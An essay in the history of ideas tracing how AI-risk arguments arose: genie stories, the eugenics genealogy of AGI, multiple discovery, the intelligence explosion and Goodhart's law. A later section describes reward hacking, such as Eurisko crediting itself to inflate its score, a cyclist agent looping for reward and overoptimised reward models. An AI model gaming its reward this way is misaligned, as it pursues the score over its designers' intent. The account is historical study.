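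Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) begins with a very long wish for good health, hedged like a legal contract, and then distinguishes three kinds of genies. With the first kind, people can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". No wish is safe with the second kind, and the third isn't very powerful or intelligent. Yudkowsky then imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who has an Outcome Pump, a device that rewinds time until events match a description. The person asks for the mother to be far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out, which satisfies the request.

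The two authors clearly make a similar point. In both accounts, a wish comes true to the letter and a close relative dies. Both also contrast what people ask for with what they should have asked for, but this closest match in wording is still weak. "Should" is the obvious English word for the contrast, and Yudkowsky could assume every reader knew the stock figure of the genie who grants wishes. People have told such stories since the myth of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

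Wiener added to the folklore by applying it to learning machines and war games. Neither appears in Yudkowsky's example, and nor does Goethe's broom. The Outcome Pump doesn't learn or think, and in a note he later put at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky stresses that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". Wiener blames the disaster on the literal-mindedness of magic, while Yudkowsky argues that human values are too complicated for any short wish to contain. A person who wants her mother out of the fire also wants her alive, uninjured and sane, along with many other things she would never think to mention.

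Yudkowsky credits the long wish in his opening to the Open-Source Wish Project, an internet attempt to write wishes so carefully that a malicious genie could find no loophole. People who enjoyed that sort of puzzle could think about how wishes go wrong without having read Wiener.

The stories therefore almost certainly came from common folklore. It is harder to say where Yudkowsky got the habit of comparing instructions to an AI with wishes, which he had been doing since at least 2004. He could have thought of it himself, since a machine that follows orders to the letter obviously resembles a genie, or picked it up from someone who got it from Wiener. Marvin Minsky, who knew Wiener's work, warned in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names* that it is dangerous not to understand how our wishes will come true. The comparison could therefore have passed from Wiener to Yudkowsky indirectly, but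 the 2007 post contains no detail distinctive to Wiener that would suggest it did.

### Did AI inherit its aims from eugenics?

People who write histories of their own field usually choose precursors they admire, but critics have proposed much less welcome ones. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal.

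Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Eugenicists wanted to improve human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others, and their ideas led to forced sterilisation in several countries. TESCREAL stands for seven movements that Gebru and Torres link: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century.

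Their genealogy has several steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A eugenicist popularised the word "transhumanism" | Documents: Julian Huxley's 1957 essay and his offices in the Eugenics Society |
| The modern transhumanist movement got its values from people like Huxley | A shared word, similar aims and a few specific echoes |
| Transhumanists helped to build the organisations that promote or fear AGI | Documents: founders, mailing lists, meetings and money |
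| Discriminatory attitudes in AI today came down this line | Mostly resemblance |

The first step is well supported. Huxley, a biologist, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The third step is also well supported. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, seven years before he founded his institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky was active on the Extropians list before he founded the Singularity Institute. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2010. The transhumanists' large part in the early history of AGI is well documented.

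The second step has a gap. Globaia's summary of the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. A shared word doesn't show that the later transhumanists took their values from Huxley, any more than "inosculate" showed that Darwin took his ideas from Blyth. Transhumanists have since put Huxley in their histories of the movement, including Bostrom's in 2005, but by then the movement was well established. If those histories are poor evidence of descent from someone admirable, they are equally poor evidence of descent from a eugenicist.

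Here too, a shared idea is stronger evidence of influence if the supposed source added it. The hope of improving human beings, or of living much longer, is far older than eugenics, so sharing it proves little. Eugenicists added the ranking of people by hereditary worth, and the fear that those they considered inferior would have too many children. Traces of this fear appear in the later movement. Bostrom's 2002 paper on threats to human survival lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. The word and the worry both come from eugenics, directly or through other people, so this is evidence of some intellectual inheritance. But Bostrom gave the threat little weight, because he expected new technology to make it irrelevant first. In 2023 he apologised for, and repudiated, a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s. The email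 is evidence of a discriminatory attitude on the list, but it does not show where the attitude came from.

Critics have attacked the bundle. In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the theory a conspiracy theory, objecting that it lumps together philosophies that contradict one another and overlooks a long left-wing tradition of hopes for technology. In the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024, Ozy Brennan complained that the theory treats quite different movements as one and takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Transhumanists also reply that they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas eugenicists wanted the state to decide who had children.

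Gebru and Torres answer the last point by counting the voluntary version as a second wave of eugenics, with different methods but many of the same attitudes. On the differences between the movements, Globaia notes in its summary that not everyone associated with them holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these movements. The claim is about the ideologies that drive the race to AGI. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of treating everyone as identical, but it makes the claim harder to test, because someone who has never heard of Huxley and disagrees with him can still count as working within his tradition.

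The last step in the genealogy is the weakest. Gebru and Torres say that racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI "as a result" of its roots. To show that, they would need to rule out the ordinary explanation that people in AI share the prejudices of their societies, for example by comparing AGI companies with similar firms that have no transhumanist connections. Gebru's earlier work gives a reason for doubt. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis programs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and unrepresentative photo collections are enough to explain much of that difference.

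On this evidence, transhumanists certainly shaped the pursuit of AGI, and some of them repeated ideas from eugenics, but nobody has shown that eugenics explains the values behind that pursuit as a whole. A historian who wants more evidence than the phrase "no doubt influenced" before accepting Wiener as an influence should also want more evidence for the claim about eugenics.

Even a perfect genealogy wouldn't show whether the arguments are good. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and Karl Pearson, who held a chair in it, developed the statistics of correlation, which statisticians still use because it works. Good's argument about machines that design better machines likewise depends on whether its premises are true, not on what Huxley thought about birth rates. Ancestry can still be a useful warning. If a field inherited the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity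 by which all minds can be ranked, its members should check whether they have any better reason to believe it.

### Searching for borrowed text by computer

Eiseley had to judge for himself which words were rare. A researcher today could search for "inosculate" in thousands of scanned books and journals and would soon find Macleay's followers using it.

Programs that look for reused text usually work in stages. They cut each text into short overlapping strings of words, list the texts that share unusually many strings, and then line up the matching passages. Take the phrases "the purpose put into the machine" and "the purpose we put into the machine". The first has four three-word strings and the second has five. They share two, "put into the" and "into the machine", out of seven different strings altogether:

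similarity = shared strings ÷ all different strings = 2 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.29

That is a high score for two passages in a large library, where most pairs share nothing. But "the goal that we gave the computer" scores zero against either phrase, although it means nearly the same. Scanning errors break up matches too, so some researchers use a program that biologists wrote to compare genes, which can match passages despite misread letters much as it matches genes despite mutations. Newer methods use language models to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. These methods can find a paraphrase, but they also match passages that merely discuss the same subject. They would probably match Wiener's genie with Yudkowsky's, and both with retellings of "The Monkey's Paw".

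Historians of the eighteenth century have studied text reuse most, because so many books from that period have been digitized. In *Text Reuse and Eighteenth-Century Histories of England*, Vaara, Tolonen and Vesanto use it to measure the sources of David Hume's *History of England* and examine how far he relied on seventeenth-century Royalist authors. Ville Vaara also studied such borrowing in a 2026 chapter. Its data and programs are public in COMHIS's *article_2025_histories_textreuse*, so anyone can rerun the search. Tolonen (2026), who describes the aim as "not to automate interpretation, but to relocate it", adds the reuse of images and the tracing of translations.

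Intellectual historians are taking up these tools too. Blau's collection on Skinner's essay has a chapter by Mikko Tolonen and Yann Ryan on computational methods in intellectual history, and one by Jacqueline Basu and Alison McQueen on contextual analysis in the computer age, which uses Hobbes as its case. Hobbes is a good choice because Skinner's doubts about Hobbes's influence on Locke depended on how common the same doctrines were in the 1650s. Nobody could read everything printed in that decade, but a computer can search whatever has been digitized and count how many authors used a given phrase before Locke did. Those counts would make it much easier to judge how strongly a shared phrase suggests influence.

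A match alone still can't show who borrowed from whom. The score is the same whichever text came first, so the historian needs dates, and even dates don't show that the later author saw the earlier text. The score is also the same if both authors copied a third text. The program may find that text if it is in the collection. If the source was a conversation, or an email from the years missing from the Extropians list archive, the program will report only the two surviving texts, which will look directly connected.

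Suppose that Hume and Paul de Rapin, whose earlier history of England Hume could consult, both print a sentence from a Royalist memoir. A program can match the sentence in all three texts, but it can't show whether Hume took it from the memoir or from Rapin. If Rapin miscopied a word and Hume has the same error, Hume probably copied Rapin.

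## Independent reinvention

Two texts can also look connected because two people independently had the same idea. Darwin, Wallace and Matthew all described natural selection, and there is little sign that any of them got it from another. Merton used the term "multiple" for a discovery or idea that two or more people reach independently, at the same time or years apart.

If people hardly ever reach the same idea independently, two authors who both describe machines designing better machines are probably connected. But if such independent discoveries, called multiples, are common, the shared idea is weak evidence of influence, and the historian has to rely instead on dated notes and on mistakes or odd examples that appear in both authors' work.

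### How often people find the same thing

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever the inventor is. Merton analysed 264 multiple discoveries in a 1961 paper, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he put the number on record in the thousands.

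Long lists like these don't show how common multiples are, because they leave out discoveries that were made only once. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, Ogburn and Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks specifically for parallel discoveries. The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove only that multiples are possible. Merton admitted another gap in the evidence, since historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed.

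Clancy gathers estimates of how often researchers independently duplicate each other's work, measured against all the work in a field. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared data bank before publication, so two economists, Hill and Stein, could see when separate teams had been working on closely related proteins. This had happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already published the result of their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the rate for a whole project is about 2.5%. The US patent office used to hold formal proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

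Famous inventions are very different. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter took about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other inventors of each. In 72 cases (38%), more than one person or team had succeeded or nearly succeeded. Counting serious failed attempts and descriptions of a device that could plausibly have worked raises the number to 105 (55%). Potter generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent, so some of these may not have been. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, says surveys show that almost all significant new technologies had several independent inventors. But Potter's figure is more reliable as a rate, because he started with a list of inventions rather than a list of cases already known to have more than one inventor.

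The gap between 3% and 38% is unsurprising, since important problems attract more people. The question of what happens when machines become cleverer than their makers is probably more like the light bulb than a protein, because it occurs to many people who take thinking machines seriously, and they need no laboratory to work on it.

### Merton's thesis

Merton thought that discoveries made by only one person need special explanation, rather than simultaneous discoveries, which people usually treat as strange coincidences. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes from the 1961 paper, he calls discoveries with one finder "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", and supposes that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently. Most apparent exceptions would then be cases where other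 researchers were working towards the same discovery but stopped when they heard that someone had made it. The historian John Hedley Brooke sums up Merton's view of these exceptions as "merely forestalled multiples".

Merton drew some evidence from the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. They couldn't preempt anyone else's work, and other people made them again. But Cavendish is only one example, and the thesis is hard to refute with any single case, because a defender can always say that someone else would have made the discovery later. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) notes that Merton himself called the thesis "apparently incorrigible".

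Wars have provided a better test by cutting groups of scientists off from each other. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Each year, the two sides' papers grew less similar in subject. In the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. If discoveries were inevitable within a few years, the two sides should have kept finding the same things. Merton could still be right that somebody would eventually make each discovery, but that wouldn't tell a historian whether an author in 1985 is likely to have reached an idea without help.

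### A model of pure luck

Suppose that many people could each find an idea, that each has only a small chance of doing so, and that nobody's success affects anybody else's. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number of finders is m, the chance that nobody finds the idea is e⁻ᵐ, and the chance that exactly one person does is m e⁻ᵐ. Historians know only about ideas that somebody found, so the share of known ideas with more than one finder is

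(1 − e⁻ᵐ − m e⁻ᵐ) ÷ (1 − e⁻ᵐ)

| Average number of finders (m) | Ideas nobody finds | Share of found ideas with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 14% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |

The protein figure of 2.9% corresponds to an m of about 0.06, and Potter's 38% to an m of about 0.9. Both values of m probably understate how easy the ideas were to find, because people tend to stop looking for a discovery once someone has published it.

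In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's multiples with a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. He pictured 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples, so that several men reach for some apples and no one reaches for others.

| Number of finders | Merton's multiples | Expected from 1,000 ideas with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
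| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The match is close except at the bottom. The same calculation gives 368 ideas with one finder and 368 that nobody finds. Luck alone would therefore produce many discoveries with a single finder, so these would need no special explanation. It would also leave over a third of possible discoveries unmade, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that discoveries are inevitable.

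The psychologist Simonton summarizes his own papers in *Abstracts 1-199*. In 1978 he reported that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the data of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. The next year he tested three explanations, chance, individual genius and the spirit of the age, on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

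Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that the simple model leaves out communication. They preferred a "contagious" Poisson distribution, in which one discovery changes the chance of another. In their version the effect was negative, because news of a discovery discourages others from repeating it. Simonton replied that a Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, and that the two are nearly equal in all three main data sets, so any contagion must be small. He found a small positive effect, in which one discovery went with a slightly higher chance of another.

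Li, Lin and Wu (2025) reported in *Is Science Inevitable?* that Merton's and Simonton's data both have a long tail, with more cases of many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. In Merton's data, 11 multiples had six or more finders, whereas Price's calculation gives about one. This is compatible with Simonton's result, since the distribution can fit the common cases well and still miss the rare ones. The tail is probably long because m varies between ideas. A few problems have hundreds of people working on them, and mixing those with ordinary problems stretches the tail.

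Li and colleagues also made their own count of multiples, using citations. They treated papers as multiples if the papers displaced the same older one, meaning that later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. This is a poor test of independence. For example, they credit the double helix to Watson and Crick and independently to Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out the opposite fault. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the usual citation measure can hide that both were breakthroughs.

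The argument over curves may matter less than it seems. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the process, some of which allowed for ideas running out or for news of successes and failures. All six gave the same distribution of multiples, but they differed in how many ideas were never found, which historians cannot count. A good fit therefore cannot show that discovery is mostly luck, though it does show that historians should expect a fair number of multiples among important ideas even if nobody copied anybody.

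### Whether they found the same thing

All these counts assume that the people on the list found the same thing. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, disputed this for the conservation of energy. He studied twelve men who had published or written down some part of the idea, mostly between 1830 and 1850. Four stated a general principle. Some of the rest held that heat and mechanical work could be exchanged at a fixed rate, and others that all the forces of nature were forms of a single force. Kuhn concluded that hardly any two of the twelve said the same thing until near the end of the period. They look like discoverers of one law because modern readers know the law and recognise parts of it in their work.

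*Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, calls Kuhn's account "as flawed as it was insightful", expands the list of pioneers from twelve to twenty, and proposes different factors that prompted them. Even if the paper is right about the causes, the twenty pioneers still said different things.

His objection applies to Darwin and Wallace too, though less strongly. Both argued that the struggle for existence preserves useful variations and so produces new species, but they disagreed about a large part of the evidence. Darwin rested much of his case on what breeders had achieved with domestic animals, whereas Wallace argued in 1858 that we can infer nothing about varieties in nature from domestic animals.

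Some independent reinventions hold up even under a strict comparison. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of the branching process, a mathematical model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of successors. The line dies out if the average number is below one and may grow without limit if it is above one. People worked this out in the 1840s and then reinvented it at least six times by 1944, for purposes as different as studying the survival of surnames and nuclear chain reactions. Their equations match, so they cannot have meant very different things.

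Most ideas about machines have no equations, so the number of people who count as having had a given idea depends on how loosely one states it. Dozens of people from Butler onwards thought that machines may escape human control, but only Bostrom held every premise in his book. The fair procedure is to write the idea down before counting who had it.

Several writers, including the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, are said to have reached the theory of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) before Keynes or at the same time. In *Anticipations of the General Theory?*, the economist Patinkin rejected these claims, mainly because he thought they were working on different problems. He counted an idea as an anticipation only if it was the author's "central message"; a matching remark that looks important only in hindsight was not enough. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that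 this test neglects what sociologists had already established about knowledge.

Patinkin's test is sensible for deciding who deserves credit for a theory, since a person who mentions an idea once and drops it has done little to develop it. It is too strict for other purposes. An idea mentioned in passing can influence a reader who sees more in it than its author did. A passing mention also shows that someone could think of the idea at the time, which may be all a historian needs when estimating how easily a second author could have thought of it independently.

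### The intelligence explosion

At least five people wrote down something like the intelligence explosion between 1948 and 1999, which makes it look like a large multiple.

| Author and date | Claim |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1948–49 | Above a critical level of complexity, automata can build automata more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive |
| Good, 1959 and 1965 | Machines that design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind, so people must give them the right aims or keep them docile |
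| Vinge, 1983 | People will soon create minds greater than their own, and nobody can predict what happens after that |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines that do computer research would double their own speed at ever shorter intervals, reaching an "infinity point" within a few years |
| Vinge, 1993 | Good's argument and Vinge's own from 1983, together |
| Yudkowsky, 1996–99 | Vinge's singularity, with the arithmetic of ever shorter doublings |

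Kuhn would treat these as different claims. Von Neumann was writing about complexity, while Vinge's short 1983 piece was about the limits of prediction. Julius Lukasiewicz had already made Vinge's point in a 1974 essay, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He thought that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict what an ultraintelligent machine would do. Lukasiewicz had obviously read Good, because the sentence before that one repeats Good's line about the survival of man almost word for word. There is no sign that Vinge had read Lukasiewicz.

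Of the early authors, Good and von Neumann are the closest pair, and both used the language of explosions. Von Neumann gave the relevant lectures in 1949, but they were not published until 1966, so Good could not have read them before he wrote "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata" in 1959. In a shorter statement from 1948, published in 1951, von Neumann mentioned automata that construct "higher entities" but not an explosion. Somebody writing on automata in 1959 would very likely have known von Neumann's work, so Good may have taken from him the idea that a machine could build something better than itself. Good himself seems to have extended that idea to intelligence and to the danger for people.

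When two authors both write of explosions, the atomic bomb is also a plausible common source. In his 1950 paper, Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile. Below a critical size, a neutron that enters from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. Above that size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in a similar way, so that one idea would set off many more. Von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, also wrote of a critical size. After 1945, any scientist thinking about a process that feeds on its own products could draw on the example of a nuclear chain reaction.

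Vinge's later statements suggest that he probably had his idea before he found Good's paper, so Good's 1959 claim and Vinge's 1983 claim may well be independent. But the two claims are different, and Vinge was quoting Good by the time he made Good's claim in 1993.

It is harder to tell whether Ray Solomonoff reached the idea independently. He had worked in artificial intelligence since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and his subject, inductive inference, is close to Good's work on probability. He therefore had more reason than most people to have read Good in the twenty years after 1965. *Omni* had also printed Vinge's piece two years before Solomonoff's paper, and Moravec already knew the general idea when Vinge met him in 1982. Such access proves very little, but it means Solomonoff can't be counted as a clearly independent finder.

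The best evidence of independence concerns Solomonoff and Yudkowsky. In 1985 Solomonoff published an argument about machines that take four years to double their speed, then two years, then one, so that infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. In December 1999 Yudkowsky described the same series, starting from two years, and asked the Extropians list whether he was the first to think of it. He probably wouldn't have asked hundreds of well-read people this if he had known about Solomonoff's version. Someone could have repeated the argument to him without naming its source, but he probably thought of it himself, since it is an easy step for anyone who knows that computers double in speed and supposes that they do the research.

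He already had the general idea from Vinge, though. Von Neumann was the only one of the five men who had nobody earlier on the list to learn from, but Vinge very likely reached his version without help from von Neumann or Good.

### Measures that become targets

The misspecified goal has a similar history in social science. Three people described a version of it within about two years:

- Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it to control something. He had in mind the relationships between money and interest rates, which the Bank had hoped to rely on.
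- Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" the same year. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching and reward publications.
- Donald Campbell, a psychologist, argued in a 1976 paper that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts what it is supposed to monitor. School test scores were one of his cases.

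Goodhart's law is named after only one of the people who had the idea. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Campbell, Kerr and Goodhart are unlikely to have copied one another, because they wrote at about the same time in different fields. But Campbell relied on earlier research on organisations, including the sociologist Peter Blau's study of an employment office, where managers judged staff by how many interviews they held and the staff hurried through them. Kerr wrote for people who knew the same literature. Goodhart, who came to the problem from central banking, is the most clearly independent.

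Goodhart and Kerr also make slightly different points. Goodhart described a regularity that held until someone tried to use it for control, while the universities in Kerr's article rewarded the wrong thing from the start. Only Kerr would pass Patinkin's test, because the idea is the subject of his whole article, whereas for Goodhart it was a remark in a paper on monetary policy. This is a good reason not to use the test to decide whose remark mattered.

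AI researchers ran into the same problem in their own programs. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by how useful they were. One rule looked for other successful rules and added its own name to their credits, which raised its score to nearly the maximum. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

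A little arithmetic explains the circles. Suppose that the program earns one point for each metre it gets closer and loses nothing for each metre it retreats. A loop that takes it ten metres closer and ten metres back earns ten points, and it can do this for ever. If it loses a point for each metre of retreat, the loop earns nothing. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this. They gave each situation s a value Φ(s), and showed that a bonus for moving from s to s′ never changes which behaviour is best if it has the form

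bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the rate at which the program discounts later rewards. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. Ten years before his textbook discussed misspecified goals, Russell was therefore working on programs that did what their reward said and not what their designers wanted. This is a more likely source for his interest in the problem than Wiener's article.

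None of these researchers seems to have got the idea from Goodhart. They noticed odd behaviour, found the fault in the reward, and explained it in the language of their own field. References to Goodhart came later. LessWrong users were discussing his law by 2010, and in 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, cited it as one of several explanations of what the paper called reward hacking. This order suggests that AI researchers saw the problem for themselves before they named it after Goodhart.

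Social science did contribute something earlier, through psychology. Reinforcement learning takes its vocabulary of reward partly from experiments on animals, and the psychologist B. F. Skinner coined the term "shaping" for rewarding a learner for getting closer to the desired behaviour. Kerr's article also opens by comparing people with monkeys and rats that look for whatever brings a reward. Kerr and the computer scientists both drew on the psychology of reinforcement, and someone who thinks of behaviour as the pursuit of reward will sooner or later notice that a person or machine can pursue the wrong reward.

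Goodhart's law has influenced AI research since it acquired the name. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set out to measure the effect in language models. They used one large model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then selected text that the imitations scored highly. The true score rose at first and later fell. In one of their methods it roughly followed the curve

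true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the text from what the model would normally write, and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, after which further effort makes things worse. They presented this as an instance of Goodhart's law. They would probably have studied the problem without him, but his law gave them a ready-made description of what they expected to find.

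### Agreement as evidence

People often cite these histories to show that the worry about AI is reasonable, since so many able people arrived at it. Merton thought that multiples help to confirm a discovery. But agreement adds support only if people reached the idea independently, just as a second witness adds weight only if they did not learn the story from the first.

Independent agreement can be much stronger evidence than repetition. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and that a competent thinker is twice as likely to arrive at it if it is true as if it is false. If five thinkers arrive at it independently, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to 89%. If one thinker arrives at it and the other four repeat it, the odds only double, and the probability is 33%.

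Most real cases fall between the two. Someone who reads an argument and accepts it has had a chance to find any mistake in it. Suppose the four later thinkers each accept a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 60% of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds by 1.33, and the probability reaches 61%. By this reckoning, Yudkowsky's agreement with Vinge is some evidence for Vinge's conclusion, but weaker evidence than if Yudkowsky had reached it before reading Vinge.

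The calculation also requires counting the people who considered the claim and rejected it, whom a timeline of early warnings leaves out. When Muehlhauser published his timeline, a commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity* complained that he was "creating a cherry picked set" by ignoring all the clever people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the ideas before 1993, and the commenter answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. Some early critics did exist, such as Arthur Samuel, who published a reply to Wiener in 1960, but most people who dismissed the argument would have left no record.

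A historian who presents Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky as a lineage is claiming that the idea passed from one to the next. An advocate who says that three brilliant people all saw the danger is treating them as independent witnesses. Both can't be true in full of the same idea, because the better the evidence that Vinge taught it to Yudkowsky, the less Yudkowsky's agreement adds to the case for it. They can both be true of different parts of the idea. Yudkowsky belongs to Vinge's lineage for the claim that superhuman minds would transform the world, and he is an independent witness, alongside Solomonoff, for the claim that the doublings could converge on a finite time.

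Even that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because independent authors can share an assumption. Merton noted that people have sometimes reached the same error independently. Brooke observes that Darwin and Wallace each remembered Malthus at the critical moment. If Malthus had been wrong about populations outrunning their food, both would have been wrong too. In 1966 the novelist D. F. Jones and a writer named Cade both described superpowers racing to build thinking machines, with one machine or its owner ending up in control of the world. Either could have thought of an arms race at the time without reading the other.

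Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both assumed that each doubling of speed takes the same amount of work as the last. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as much work. The machines are twice as fast each time, so each interval is r/2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes T years and r is less than 2, the total time is

T ÷ (1 − r/2)

With T = 4 and r = 1, the total is Solomonoff's eight years. With r = 1.5, it is sixteen. If r is 2 or more, the intervals never get shorter and the infinity point never comes. The fact that two people independently did the same sum is good evidence that the sum is right, but almost no evidence about r, because neither of them had measured it.
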